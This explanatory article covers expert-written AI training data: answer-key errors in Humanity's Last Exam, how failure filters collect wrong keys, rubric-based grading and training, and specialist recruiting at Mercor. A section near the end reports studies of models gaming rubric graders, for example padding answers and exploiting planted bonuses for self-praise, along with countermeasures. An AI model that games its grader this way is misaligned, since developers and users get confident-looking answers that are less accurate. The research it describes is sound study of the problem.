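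Nearly 1,000 people from more than 500 institutions in 50 countries contributed questions. Most were professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees. The organisers offered prizes instead of hiring contractors at an hourly rate, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone whose question was accepted could also be a co-author of the paper. Each contributor had to supply a short answer and a detailed solution. The rules excluded open-ended questions and anything a web search could settle. In one published example, the answer is the number of paired tendons that a particular small bone supports in hummingbirds. That answer is easy to check, but a small whole number is also fairly easy to guess. Mathematics makes up 41% of the benchmark and the humanities and social sciences together 9%, partly because the organisers emphasised mathematics, and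 probably also because mathematics has more questions with a single short answer.

In *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the version of the paper published in *Nature*, a question could go to human reviewers only after several leading models had failed it. An exact-answer question passed if the models couldn't solve it, and a multiple-choice question passed if they did worse on average than random guessing. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, which produced about 13,000 questions that the models failed. Reviewers with graduate degrees in the relevant fields helped contributors improve these questions and narrowed them down to 6,000 candidates. The organisers published 2,500 and kept a separate private set to check whether a model had merely learned the public questions.

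Scores were low at first. GPT-4o got 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1% and o1 8.0%. This was partly by design, as the organisers acknowledge, because they had thrown out the questions that existing models could answer. Scores then rose quickly:

- GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, scored 25.3%.
- By January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro Preview was leading with 38.3%, according to an article from the University of Sydney (2026).
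- By August 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 55.5% and Claude Opus 5 54.9% on Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam*, a results page from a benchmarking firm.

Some of the increase could come from developers tuning their models to the test, as the Sydney article argues, since anyone can download the public questions. But the top score rose from under 10% to over 50% in less than two years, which also fits what happened on other difficult benchmarks. The rise is more impressive given that some of the answer keys are wrong, because a model gets no credit for a correct answer that doesn't match the key.

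### What the audits found

Reviewers for Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) did not have to verify a contributor's full solution if doing so would take more than five minutes. Many of the questions take an expert much longer than that to solve.

FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI for science, used human reviewers and AI to check the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam against published literature. It concluded that about 29% had incorrect or misleading answers, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The organisers' own audits produced lower figures. Phan and colleagues put the rate of expert disagreement at 15.4%, and at about 18% in a separate review of biology, chemistry and health questions. With only one reviewer, the figure was 25%. The number of reviewers matters when interpreting any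 audit, because a lone reviewer can be wrong and some objections disappear when another expert looks at them.

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba reviewed all 2,500 questions and accepted only 668 unchanged. They revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain, because experts disagreed or the team lacked the knowledge to decide. These numbers make HLE look worse than it is. Many of the revisions corrected only the explanation that accompanies the answer, which doesn't affect scores, and others fixed notation. But when the problem was in the answer itself, the answer was usually wrong.

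The team's test scores give a better estimate of how many revisions mattered. On text-only questions whose wording or answer the team had changed, GPT-5.2's score rose from 14.4% to 52.5% (38 points). On all text-only questions, it rose from 33.4% to 43.3% (10 points). If its score on the unchanged questions stayed about the same, the changed ones make up roughly a quarter of the total (10/38). Most of the other models' scores imply nearly the same share.

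Zhai and colleagues used AI models to help find suspect questions and suggest repairs. Human experts made the final decisions, but if the models' answers influenced the experts, that alone would raise scores. Alibaba also makes some of the models in the test.

One of their corrections shows that it can be hard to decide what counts as an error. In speculative decoding, one model drafts tokens and another accepts or rejects them. The question was how often the second model accepts a draft if the two models are identical. The original key gave a rate below 100%, on the grounds that computer chips do the two calculations slightly differently. The auditors changed the answer to exactly 100%, which is what the algorithm's formula gives. An engineer who had run such a system could defend the original answer, so the question arguably needed clearer wording more than a new key.

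Wrong answer keys also exaggerated how overconfident models were. HLE asks models how confident they are, and the organisers reported that models often gave wrong answers with high confidence. On the questions that Zhai and colleagues changed, GPT-5.2's calibration error, a measure of the gap between confidence and accuracy, fell from 63 to 28 after the corrections, because the old keys had marked some of its confident right answers wrong. Across all the text-only questions the error fell only from 45 to 36, so much of the overconfidence was real.

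Claude Fable 5 scored 55.5%. If between 15.4% and 26% of the answer keys are wrong and the model matched none of those, it would have answered between 66% and 75% of the other questions correctly.

### How a filter for failures collects wrong keys

Hurried reviewing explains why errors stayed in HLE, and the filter helps to explain why there were so many to begin with. It keeps questions that models fail, whether they fail because the question is hard or because the answer key is wrong. A question writer who has made a mistake therefore sees the same result as one who has found a real weakness in the models.

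Suppose specialists submit 1,000 questions, of which 50 (5%) have wrong answer keys, and the filter keeps those a model gets wrong. Assume for now that the model never gives the same wrong answer as a bad key, so all 50 get through. The number of sound questions that get through depends on how good the model is.

| Model's accuracy on questions with sound keys | Sound questions kept | Wrong keys kept | Share of kept questions with wrong keys |
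|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 855 | 50 | 6% |
| 80% | 190 | 50 | 21% |
| 95% | about 48 | 50 | 51% |

In general, if e is the share of wrong keys among the submissions and a is the model's accuracy on the sound ones, then

share of wrong keys among kept questions = e / (e + (1 − e)(1 − a))

The specialists are equally careful in every row of the table, so the quality of the data falls only because the model improves. Past a certain point, most of what the filter keeps is mistakes.

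The assumption that models never match a wrong key is a little too strong. Models scored between 8% and 20% on the faulty questions before Zhai and colleagues corrected them. If the model matches 15% of wrong keys, the 21% in the table falls to about 18%.

About 13,000 HLE questions came out of 70,000 attempts, so if 5% of the attempts had wrong answer keys and all of those got through, 3,500 of the 13,000 would have been wrong, or 27%. This is only an illustration, since nobody has published the original error rate, contributors may have tried several versions of the same question, and reviewers presumably caught some of the mistakes. But it shows that an error rate like the one the auditors found can arise even when question writers aren't careless.

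In a benchmark, wrong keys make models look worse than they are. In training, if the model never gives the key's wrong answer, all its attempts score 0 and the lab only wastes some computing. But a wrong key does damage if the model sometimes makes the same mistake. Suppose the lawyer's key for the warehouse question says $30,000. In seven of eight attempts the model correctly answers $20,000, and once it carelessly multiplies three months by $10,000. The average score is 0.125, so the careless attempt gets +0.875 and each correct one gets −0.125, which teaches the model to be careless. Faulty software tests can do the same to a model that is learning to program.

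### Physics problems without a filter

By contrast, Chandra and colleagues did not reject problems for being solvable by AI, because they wanted a representative sample of the calculations physicists do. They asked physicists for the hardest problems they could think of in their areas, provided that the answer was easy to verify, hard to guess and unpublished. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less without AI.

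GPT-6 Astra, running in OpenAI's Codex software with web access, solved 49 of the 50 at an average cost of under $3. The team initially thought it had got several more wrong, but when they checked with the physicists who had written those problems, they found subtle errors in the original solutions. Astra's answers matched the corrected solutions in every case. The one problem it failed was to find an equation that would produce a given curve, and the intended solution involves some play on the terms of the question.

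If the team had kept only the problems that Astra appeared to fail, it would have ended up with one rather tricky question and several with wrong answer keys. Specialists wrote those keys for variations of their own research, so a lab can't solve the problem just by hiring better people.

The score of 49 may be slightly generous. The team describes going back to the experts where Astra seemed to be wrong, which would have missed any mistake that Astra shared with an expert. Some of the experts had used AI tools on their solutions, which makes shared mistakes more likely. The team also ran each agent only once in each setting. After the final runs, it found two problems whose conventions weren't fully specified, so it accepted more than one answer to them. None of this changes the main result much, and Astra still solved 46 problems without web access.

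The same set also shows that difficulty depends on the model. These problems would be nearly worthless for training Astra, but DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved only 27 of them with web access, and GLM 5.3 solved 21. Both are Chinese models with publicly available weights. A provider with problems at this level could still sell them to a lab whose models are some way behind the best.

### Checking the keys

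The most reliable remedy is to have another specialist solve the problem without seeing the key. A question could enter GPQA's Diamond set only if both specialist checkers reached the author's answer. In the last row of the table above, the filter keeps about 48 sound questions and 50 with wrong keys. Suppose an independent solver gets 80% of the sound questions right and makes the same mistake as the author on 2% of the others. Keeping only the questions on which solver and author agree leaves about 38 sound ones and one with a wrong key, which reduces the share of wrong keys from 51% to under 3%.

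This also throws out ten sound questions, probably the hardest ones, which the lab wanted most. It is also expensive, because the solver has to work without the author's head start. If a problem takes its author a day to adapt and another expert several days to solve, checking the answer key costs more than writing the question.

AI models can make it easier to find wrong answer keys by identifying which questions to check. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of how well language models reason about statistics, tested several models on 73 multiple-choice questions from existing exams. The researchers manually reviewed every question on which at most one model matched the answer key, and found two wrong keys, both in the same high-school exam. The other questions with very low scores were difficult, relied on images or referred back to earlier questions, so a model's disagreement with a key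 justifies checking the key but doesn't prove it wrong. This method also misses wrong keys when the models make the same mistake as the question's author.

When reviewers find a mistake, they can often correct the question. Zhai and colleagues had two teams of experts propose repairs independently, and other experts then chose between the proposals or combined them. The researchers attempted repairs only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where they thought they could establish the right answer.

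*VeRA* (2026) describes a system that generates new variants of competition mathematics problems, along with a program that calculates the answers. Experts audited 220 fresh items, nearly all of them new variants, and found no errors. Of 2,299 harder versions, only 1,733 (75%) passed at first, and another 454 passed after repairs. New variants at the same level are therefore easy to produce and reliable, but they don't help much once a model has mastered the method. Labs have more need of harder problems, which also most need an expert to check them.

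Benchmark developers can correct their answer keys after publication. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced HLE in its overall index of model ability with HLE-Diamond, a refined 1,000-question version, and revised ambiguous or erroneous questions in another of its tests. Scores on the new version aren't comparable with the old ones. In Zhai and colleagues' test, correcting both the questions and the answers raised GPT-5.2's result by ten points.

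## 2025: writing the criteria by which open-ended work is graded

Even a perfect answer key is useful only for questions with one right answer, and a lot of professional work has no single right answer. Two good lawyers will redraft clause 12 of the warehouse contract in different words, and perhaps with different strategies. A diagnosis may be right or wrong, but the doctor also has to decide which test to order first, what to tell a frightened patient and when to send them to hospital. A program can't grade an essay by comparing it with another essay. In 2025, researchers began using rubrics to train models on this kind of work.

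With a rubric, the specialist sets the standard once and a model grader applies it to every attempt, which saves the specialist a lot of time. Suppose a lab makes 100 passes over the warehouse task with 16 attempts each time. If the lawyer took five minutes to read each attempt, grading that one task would take 133 hours.

### Writing a rubric

*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the provider Scale AI, describes how 182 professionals wrote 1,100 questions in law and finance, with 19,356 criteria for grading the answers. The legal contributors all had law degrees. Those in finance needed a master's degree, a chartered financial analyst's qualification or at least six years' experience.

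The specialist first writes the task. Akyürek and colleagues asked for questions that professionals or their clients would really ask, and discouraged exam questions. They also encouraged contributors to hint at the jurisdiction where it mattered, because lawyers in different countries can correctly give opposite answers.

Next, the specialist lists the facts the answer must contain, the merits it should have and the errors for which it should lose points. Each criterion should test one thing, have a yes-or-no answer that most readers would agree on, and contain all the information the grader needs. "Notes that the $30,000 cap is far below the stock's usual value of about $2 million" is a usable criterion, but "Shows good commercial judgement" is not, even though the lawyer is really looking for good judgement. Criteria also shouldn't overlap, or the model loses points twice for the same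 mistake.

Contributors to PRBench weighted each criterion by putting it in one of six classes, from critically important to critically detrimental, and then choosing a number within that class. The weights run from −10 to +10. A criterion gets 8 or more if the answer fails without it, and 1 to 3 if it describes a useful extra.

The specialist then tries the list on real model answers. For *ProfBench*, a benchmark from NVIDIA (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025), 38 specialists in chemistry, physics, finance and consulting wrote 80 tasks with about 15 to 60 criteria each. They justified every criterion in writing, then used the criteria to mark answers from three leading models. A trial like this exposes vague wording. It can also show which criteria are useless for training because all of a model's attempts meet them.

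Much of the work is revision. Reviewers on ProfBench marked 41.4% of the criteria as needing improvement at some stage, and each task took its author 10 to 20 hours. For PRBench, a second expert reviewed and edited each rubric. Finally, an independent expert judged whether each criterion was valid, and agreement was 93.9%.

### From criteria to a score

The usual score is the weighted sum of the criteria an answer meets, divided by the total positive weight:

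score = (sum of the weights of all criteria met) / (sum of the positive weights)

An answer "meets" a penalty criterion when it makes the error described, and it loses points as a result. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) uses this formula in its open-source grading software and raises any negative result to 0.

Suppose the lawyer keeps the four criteria for the warehouse review and adds a penalty for relying on a law or clause that does not exist. The positive weights add up to 17. The table shows the scores of three answers, each named after its main fault.

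| Criterion | Weight | Deletes the cap | Cites an invented law | Says to sign first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notices that the cap covers loss of goods | 5 | yes | yes | yes |
| Compares the cap with the value of the stock | 4 | yes | yes | yes |
| Proposes a separate cap tied to the insurance | 5 | no | yes | yes |
| Leaves the general cap in place | 3 | no | yes | yes |
| Relies on a law or clause that does not exist | −6 | no | yes | no |
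| Score | | 9/17 = 53% | 11/17 = 65% | 17/17 = 100% |

The answer with the invented law scores higher than the honest but clumsy one. If the lawyer thinks that order is wrong, they could raise the penalty to 10 points, which would cut the first answer's score to 41%.

The answer with full marks is arguably the worst of the three. It contains everything on the list, but it advises the client to sign the draft now and ask for changes afterwards, when the operator has no reason to agree. The lawyer didn't include a penalty for this advice because no competent colleague would give it. Until somebody reads the answer and adds a penalty, the grader will keep giving full marks to answers like it, and training will make the advice more common.

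Some teams instead award points for each error an answer avoids. Under that formula, a blank page would score 6/23, or 26%. The choice hardly matters for training, because both formulas put answers in the same order and the algorithm uses only the differences within a group of attempts. The exception is a group with several negative totals, because raising them all to 0 hides which was worst.

### How reliable model graders are

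To choose a grader, Akyürek and colleagues had two experts and several models mark the same answers on 101 tasks. The experts agreed with each other with a kappa of 0.59. Two OpenAI models, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, agreed with the experts at about 0.60, and Claude Haiku 4.5 at 0.54. The two OpenAI models were therefore about as reliable as a second expert, though 0.59 is not a high standard. Experts seem to find it easier to agree that a criterion is fair than to agree on whether an answer meets it.

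ProfBench found much closer agreement, with a kappa of 0.912 when three specialists in the same field marked 1,127 pairs of answers and criteria. The two figures use different versions of kappa and cover different fields. ProfBench's criteria may also be easier to apply, since many concern whether a report states a particular fact, while PRBench includes criteria on matters such as how an answer handles uncertainty.

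Model graders did less well on ProfBench. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 78.2% on a measure that rewards agreement with the specialists and deducts points for favouring particular models' answers. Running it on the test cost $41.46. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B scored 1.5 points less but cost only $0.50, which makes it very attractive to anyone who has to grade every attempt in a training run.

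Graders also make some kinds of mistakes more often than others. In a set of 100 synthetic chatbot conversations, Rao and Callison-Burch found that Gemini 3 Flash recognised 70% of the answers labelled too short but only 14% of those labelled too long. On questions about AI research, two graders disagreed on about 28% of the criteria that called for critical analysis, compared with 14–15% of those that asked for lists or depth. Showing a grader five marked examples raised its accuracy on university chemistry answers from 78.0% to 80.7%. Taking a majority vote from repeated runs of the same model barely helped the best grader and made another slightly worse.

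### Rubrics as Rewards

The July 2025 paper by Gunjal and colleagues was an early test of whether rubrics written for individual questions could be used to train a model as well as evaluate one. Under its four requirements, a rubric should draw on expert knowledge, cover several aspects of quality including common errors, give important criteria more weight than minor ones, and let the grader check each criterion separately without knowing the field.

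Because few human-written rubrics existed, Gunjal and colleagues had OpenAI models write them for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions. They gave the models a reference answer to each question in place of an expert's input. The rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria, and the models labelled each one as essential, important, optional or a pitfall.

One of the published examples shows how hard it is to set weights. The task is to decide how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends about 150, because correcting the acidosis too fast is dangerous. The rubric gives five points for the formula and five for the safe dose, but deducts only one for failing to mention the danger of giving the full amount. An answer that recommended all 780 without a warning could earn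 five points for the formula and three for using the patient's details, then lose one, for a total of 7 out of 22, when a doctor might reasonably want it to get 0.

The team trained Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and compared several ways of producing the reward:

- The grader gave each answer a mark from 1 to 10 with no guidance.
- It gave the same kind of mark after reading a reference answer.
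- It checked every answer against one fixed list of generic criteria.
- It checked the criteria written for that question, and a program added up the weights.
- It read the criteria written for that question and gave a single overall mark.

The last method worked best, beating unguided marking by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA Diamond. The generic list did worse because it left out what individual questions required. A rubric therefore seems to help even when nobody does the arithmetic, because the grader knows what to look for.

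In the smaller HealthBench experiment, giving the grader an expert reference answer produced about two thirds of the gain achieved with rubrics based on references. Training on unguided marks produced a score of 23.9%, adding the reference answer raised it to 31.7%, and rubrics based on references raised it to 35.9%. Rubrics that a model wrote without a reference scored only 0.3 points higher than the reference answer alone, though Gunjal and colleagues describe this difference as significant.

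To test grading, the team took answers that practitioners had approved, made a deliberately worse version of each, and asked graders of different sizes to score both. Rubrics made every grader more accurate, and small graders improved most. Rubrics based on references also worked better than rubrics written without them.

Importance labels and pitfalls made little difference. Removing the pitfalls left the score at 37.2%, and removing the importance labels raised it to 38.8%. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that models are bad at predicting which errors matter, a task that often needs human experience. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about penalties written by specialists.

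GPT-4o-mini graded the models both in training and for the main HealthBench results, so part of the 31% gain could come from learning what that grader rewards. The 7% gain on GPQA Diamond doesn't have this problem, since that test's questions are multiple choice.

Rao and Callison-Burch got a more modest result with criteria that experts had curated. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 320 prompts with detailed instructions, at a grading cost of about $12. The average training score rose from 0.774 in the first pass over the data to 0.825 in the third, then fell in the last two. On 81 other prompts, the best of ten saved versions improved the score from 0.756 to 0.795, but the researchers had used the same prompts to pick that version, which inflates its score. When they generated new answers and used a different grader, the gain shrank to 0.023 and could have been due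 to chance. The model improved most in style, phrasing and format, and it still failed some criteria about content and facts.

### Making 100 judgements go further

Writing a separate rubric for every question is expensive at 10 to 20 hours a task. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), Bansal, Amer and colleagues at the investment company Vanguard tried to get more out of a fixed amount of specialist time. The task they studied was rewriting a user's question so that a search system finds the right documents.

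Specialists graded about 100 rewritten questions as 0, 1 or 2 and explained why some worked better than others. The team condensed the explanations into four criteria with fixed weights: keeping the user's meaning (0.35), keeping names and other key details (0.25), being specific (0.25) and being well formed (0.15). The team checked a model grader's scores against the specialists' scores, then used that grader throughout training alongside an automatic measure of whether the search had found the answer.

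Partial credit gave the model more to learn from. When the reward depended only on whether the search succeeded, scores differed within just 6.5% of groups of eight attempts. A graded measure of search success raised this to 41.4%, and adding the rubric raised it to about 44%. The rubric mainly improved the quality of the results. With the graded search measure alone, the system found the answer in its top three documents 71.9% of the time, the same as with no rewriting. With the rubric, it did so 74.0% of the time.

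The paper's headline improvement of up to 6 percentage points is measured against simpler rewards that made searches worse than not rewriting the question. The gain of about two points over no rewriting is a fairer figure. The test was run on a 1.7-billion-parameter model. It used public general-knowledge questions instead of financial documents, so it didn't depend much on the specialists' knowledge of finance.

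Bansal and colleagues used the same four criteria for every question, an approach that did poorly for Gunjal and colleagues. The results probably differed because good search queries all need roughly the same qualities, whereas the facts a good medical answer must contain vary by question. A reusable rubric can save specialists a lot of time on narrow, repetitive work, but there is less reason to expect it to work for contract reviews.

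### Whether taste fits in a rubric

The economist Tyler Cowen raised a more basic objection when he interviewed Foody on *Conversations with Tyler*. Foody had said that the ideal data for teaching a model poetry would be a rubric written by people with excellent taste. Cowen replied that Immanuel Kant, in the *Critique of Judgment*, had essentially defined taste as what a rubric can't capture.

Foody answered that in such cases labs can go back to preference labels, with people who have good taste making the choices. He in effect accepted Cowen's point for at least some work, since nobody has to explain a choice. But nobody can inspect the standard a reward model learns from those choices, whereas a lawyer can read a rubric and find the bad criterion.

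The objection is weaker than it sounds for most professional work, because Kant was concerned with general rules and a rubric usually covers one task. The lawyer can write down what is commercially sensible for this warehouse and this client without defining commercial judgement. A model trained on enough such cases may learn the general skill. The objection is stronger where an answer can be good in a way the grader didn't foresee, which is normal in poetry but also happens in law. If a model advised the vaccine maker to insure its own stock, the advice might solve the problem completely and still earn none of the five points for a separate cap.

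It is also unclear whose taste preference labels should reflect. Cowen mentioned studies in which readers preferred AI poems to human ones, even though people with "taste" considered the AI poems worse. Foody said Mercor generally thinks about what the heaviest users of AI products would want, and lets the labs decide how far to follow the experts instead. He also wants the poets who grade for Mercor to disagree somewhat, because they would miss unusual cases if they agreed too much.

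### When specialists disagree

Disagreement matters more when a user may be suicidal or psychotic. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes work with more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners, who wrote ideal responses, analysed and rated model answers, and advised on the general approach. OpenAI set out its standards in detailed guides to good and bad behaviour, and consulted outside experts about them.

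Clinicians reviewed more than 1,800 model responses in difficult conversations and found 39–52% fewer undesirable responses from the new version of GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. But they agreed with one another on whether a response was desirable only 71–77% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had chosen at random.

A rough calculation suggests that a clinician who writes a rubric alone would depart from the majority view on about one response in six or seven. Suppose each clinician takes the majority view of a response with probability q, independently of the others. Two clinicians then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which equals 71–77% when q is about 82–87%. If one clinician wrote hundreds of rubrics, the same departures would recur, and the model would learn them as if they were settled practice.

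Better instructions, such as the hints about jurisdiction in PRBench, remove some disagreement. Some comes from carelessness, which a second reviewer can catch. But two careful clinicians with the same facts may still differ on whether a chatbot should gently contradict a delusion or first acknowledge the fear behind it. A majority vote can turn this into a yes or no, but it doesn't make the minority wrong. A rubric writer could accept either approach, give the criterion a low weight or leave it out, and each choice changes what the model learns.

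OpenAI ultimately settles such questions for the model in its guides, and its automated tests measure compliance with them. On difficult mental health conversations, compliance rose from 27% for the previous GPT-5 to 92% for the new one. In the clinicians' ratings, the new model gave 39% fewer undesirable responses than GPT-4o in the same area. The two results have different baselines, but the clinicians' figure is better evidence of good care, because OpenAI used the guides to teach the model as well as to test it.

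### Models that learn to satisfy the criteria

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways a model can score well on a rubric without doing good work. The grader may give credit for criteria the answer doesn't meet, or the rubric may leave out something important.

The Scale AI team trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions, once with the cheap GPT-4o-mini as the grader and once with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, they asked three frontier models whether the Qwen model met the criteria it had just started getting credit for. With the weak grader in medicine, all three rejected 39% of the new credits early in training and 65% later. In science, the figure rose from 63% to 75%. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

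The most common error, making up about a third of more than 53,000 cases, was to mark a criterion as met when the answer satisfied only one of its two requirements. The lawyer's criterion about a separate cap tied to the insurance is open to this error, since a grader might give all five points for a separate cap at an arbitrary figure. Graders also gave credit for claims that an answer only implied, or for being on the right topic. The strong grader made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions, but far fewer of them.

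A better grader did not fix the gaps in the rubrics. Frontier models compared a model's answers before and after medical training with the strong grader. They chose the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they judged without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

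The way the rubrics were weighted probably explains much of this. About 90% of the weight rewarded an answer for including something, and less than 9% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. A model could therefore earn points by writing more, and the answers did become longer and contain more false claims. Specialists can list the facts an answer needs, but they can't list every way it might mislead. The physicians who wrote the rubrics for HealthBench did somewhat better, with about 22% of the weight depending on avoiding something. No human specialists compared the answers in this experiment, so the finding that they got worse relies on grading by other models.

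Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted such weaknesses to study how models find them. They added a bonus to the grader's score whenever an answer contained a chosen feature, such as certain words, a blessing or self-praise. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight experiments, starting between steps 68 and 478 of training. It found a feature sooner if good answers already tended to have it, because training was reinforcing it anyway. Ordinary training raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

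### What reduces the gaming

Developers can't tell when to stop training from the training grader's scores. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, and regularly had Claude Sonnet 4.6 mark the model's answers to a separate test. Sonnet's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. In science, Sonnet's score fell from 67.5% to about 46%.

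To counter this, Yang and colleagues ignore a random 30–50% of the criteria at each training step. They ignore the same ones for every attempt at a prompt so that the scores remain comparable. A trick that satisfies one criterion then earns a reward only some of the time. If several criteria repeat the same requirement, random omission rarely removes them all. With three such criteria and a 50% chance of dropping each, all three disappear only one time in eight. They therefore also tried dropping similar criteria together, which helped further.

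Dropping criteria at random slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. In science, the final score was about 53% instead of 46%, still far below the peak. A lab could get a better result by stopping training at the peak, but it would need a more reliable measure than the training score to recognise it.

Mahmoud and colleagues found a measure that doesn't require an expensive second grader. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then compared the probability it assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the model learns the rubric's criteria. In all four main training runs, this measure reached its best value within 100 steps of the point where the three frontier models rated the answers highest.

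Other methods change the rubric itself. *RubricArmor* (2026) fixes defects before training, and *MetaRubric* (2026) rewrites and reweights criteria during training in response to the model's errors. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest adding penalties for particular failures, though they did not test this. A specialist could find those failures by reading the highest-scoring answers and writing down what is wrong with them.

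## How a talent marketplace recruits, tests and manages specialists

A rubric can't be better than the judgement of the person who writes it. Labs pay providers to find and test hundreds of lawyers or chemists because few labs are set up to do it themselves. Mercor, which began as a recruiting business, publishes detailed guides for its contractors, so its process is fairly easy to follow from a lab's order to the finished data.

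### The lab's order

Suppose a lab wants its model to give better commercial advice and orders 500 contract-review tasks like the warehouse case, each with a rubric. The lab and Mercor must agree on what the tasks cover, who is qualified to write them and what counts as finished. According to 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* ("The fierce rise of AI data companies", 2026), providers base their prices largely on what the specialists usually earn for similar work and how long the tasks take. Writing rubrics, building environments and checking for errors can raise the price.

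Each ProfBench task took 10 to 20 hours to write. At 15 hours each, 500 tasks would take 7,500 hours, or ten weeks for 50 lawyers who each work 15 hours a week. Contrary Research, which is part of a venture capital firm, puts Mercor's average pay at $85 an hour as of October 2025. At that rate, the lawyers alone would cost $637,500.

A job title is too vague for an order like this. Chirag Mahapatra, a vice president at Mercor, told 虎嗅网 that finding an engineer who writes good Python is no longer enough. Mercor also needs to see how that person connects different tools inside a customer-management system. The warehouse project needs lawyers who have negotiated storage or transport contracts, because a divorce lawyer would have to guess which clauses an operator will give up.

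### Finding candidates

Labs' requests often come at short notice, so Mercor recruits people before it has work for them. Its closed listing for a *Technical Reviewer* now directs applicants to a listing for machine-learning experts that stays open even in weeks with no matching project. Mercor also pays for referrals and reuses old test results. Mercor says that anyone who passes one of its recommended assessments is automatically considered for new roles that use the same one. A hiring manager can make an "instant offer" based on earlier results. Mercor collects endorsements from contractors' teammates in weekly surveys and at the end of projects.

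Other providers built their pools differently. Contrary Research reports that Handshake runs a college recruiting network with 18 million students and alumni, Turing has more than 3 million software developers in its pool, and Surge AI has about a million annotators. Mercor had evaluated 468,000 applicants by February 2025. A large pool helps most when the lab wants a common skill, but it may still contain very few lawyers who have negotiated with warehouse operators.

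Requirements and pay vary a lot between jobs. The table compares Mercor's 2026 listing *Generalist (Must own MacBook)*, the technical reviewer's job, and FindMyRemote's copy of a listing for an insurance specialist, *Policy Administration Expert*.

| Role | Main requirements | Hourly pay |
|---|---|---|
| Generalist who writes research questions, answers and evaluation material | Current or recent master's studies, or a bachelor's degree from a "prestigious institution" and 2–3 years' experience; a recent Mac | $50–60 |
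| Insurance specialist | Experience in work such as premium audits or state filings; ability to turn reasoning into rubrics | Up to $75 |
| Technical reviewer of reinforcement learning environments | Background in reinforcement learning, computer science or applied AI research; based in the US | $80–100 |

Mercor has also advertised $150 an hour for poets, as Cowen mentioned on Conversations with Tyler.

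Mercor can check most of these requirements against a résumé, and there is some evidence that credentials matter. For example, specialists did far better than skilled outsiders on GPQA's questions. But that result compares large groups on exam questions, so it doesn't show which of two qualified chemists will write the better rubric.

### The AI interview

Applicants then have an on-camera interview with an AI interviewer, usually for about 20 minutes. According to Mercor, it asks questions specific to the role, produces a transcript and evaluates the answers. The interview for generalists takes only three minutes. Candidates can retake an interview up to three times, but hiring managers can see how many times they did. Mercor describes the interview as its "standard and only method for screening candidates", although it also uses written tests and people may review the results.

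The best available evidence on such interviews comes from micro1, a competitor that also began as a recruiter and now sells training data. *Better Together* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on micro1's AI interview, which lasts 30 to 40 minutes. In one of them, 1,108 candidates for four technical jobs completed the interview. Some recruiters saw only a candidate's résumé and a score based on it, while others also saw the AI's report. Each recruiter chose a shortlist, and hiring managers then interviewed the shortlisted candidates without knowing which recruiters had seen the report. Of the candidates shortlisted with the report, 46% passed the managers' interview, compared with 29% of the others.

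The other experiment added the AI interview to a normal hiring process with 34,493 applications, and the pass rate was 20 percentage points higher. Both estimates are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of about 1 to 34 points for the first experiment and −3 to 43 for the second. Two of the four researchers had ties to micro1, and one of them was its chief executive, Ali Ansari.

The interview seems to work partly by exposing exaggerated résumés. In the larger experiment, the AI rated about 21% of those who completed the interview "Not Familiar" with a required skill they had listed. The interview added less information about experienced candidates. Aka and colleagues used older data to predict who would pass the final interview. They measured accuracy as the chance that a candidate who passed would get a higher predicted score than one who failed. Adding the AI's report raised accuracy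 from 0.62 to 0.79 for junior jobs, but only from 0.78 to 0.86 for others. Most of the people Mercor wants for a contract-review project would be in the experienced group.

The outcome in these experiments was also only another interview, and someone who talks well may pass both without being good at the job. Jabarian and Henkel (2026), in *Voice AI in Firms*, came closer to measuring performance. They randomly assigned about 70,000 job applicants to AI or human interviewers, and those interviewed by AI were 12% more likely to get an offer. The jobs were in customer service, and people still made the hiring decisions, according to a summary from Chicago Booth. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI in hiring, adds that applicants interviewed by AI were also more likely to start work and stay for the first months. Among hires with performance records,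 performance did not differ significantly between the two groups.

A spoken interview suits customer service, which is mostly conversation, better than rubric writing, which is careful, solitary written work. None of these experiments measured the quality of training data, and we found no published test of whether AI interviews or credentials predict it. A provider could run one fairly easily by admitting some applicants regardless of their interview scores and having specialists grade their first ten tasks without knowing those scores. Admitting only high scorers would hide most of the relationship between interview scores and data quality.

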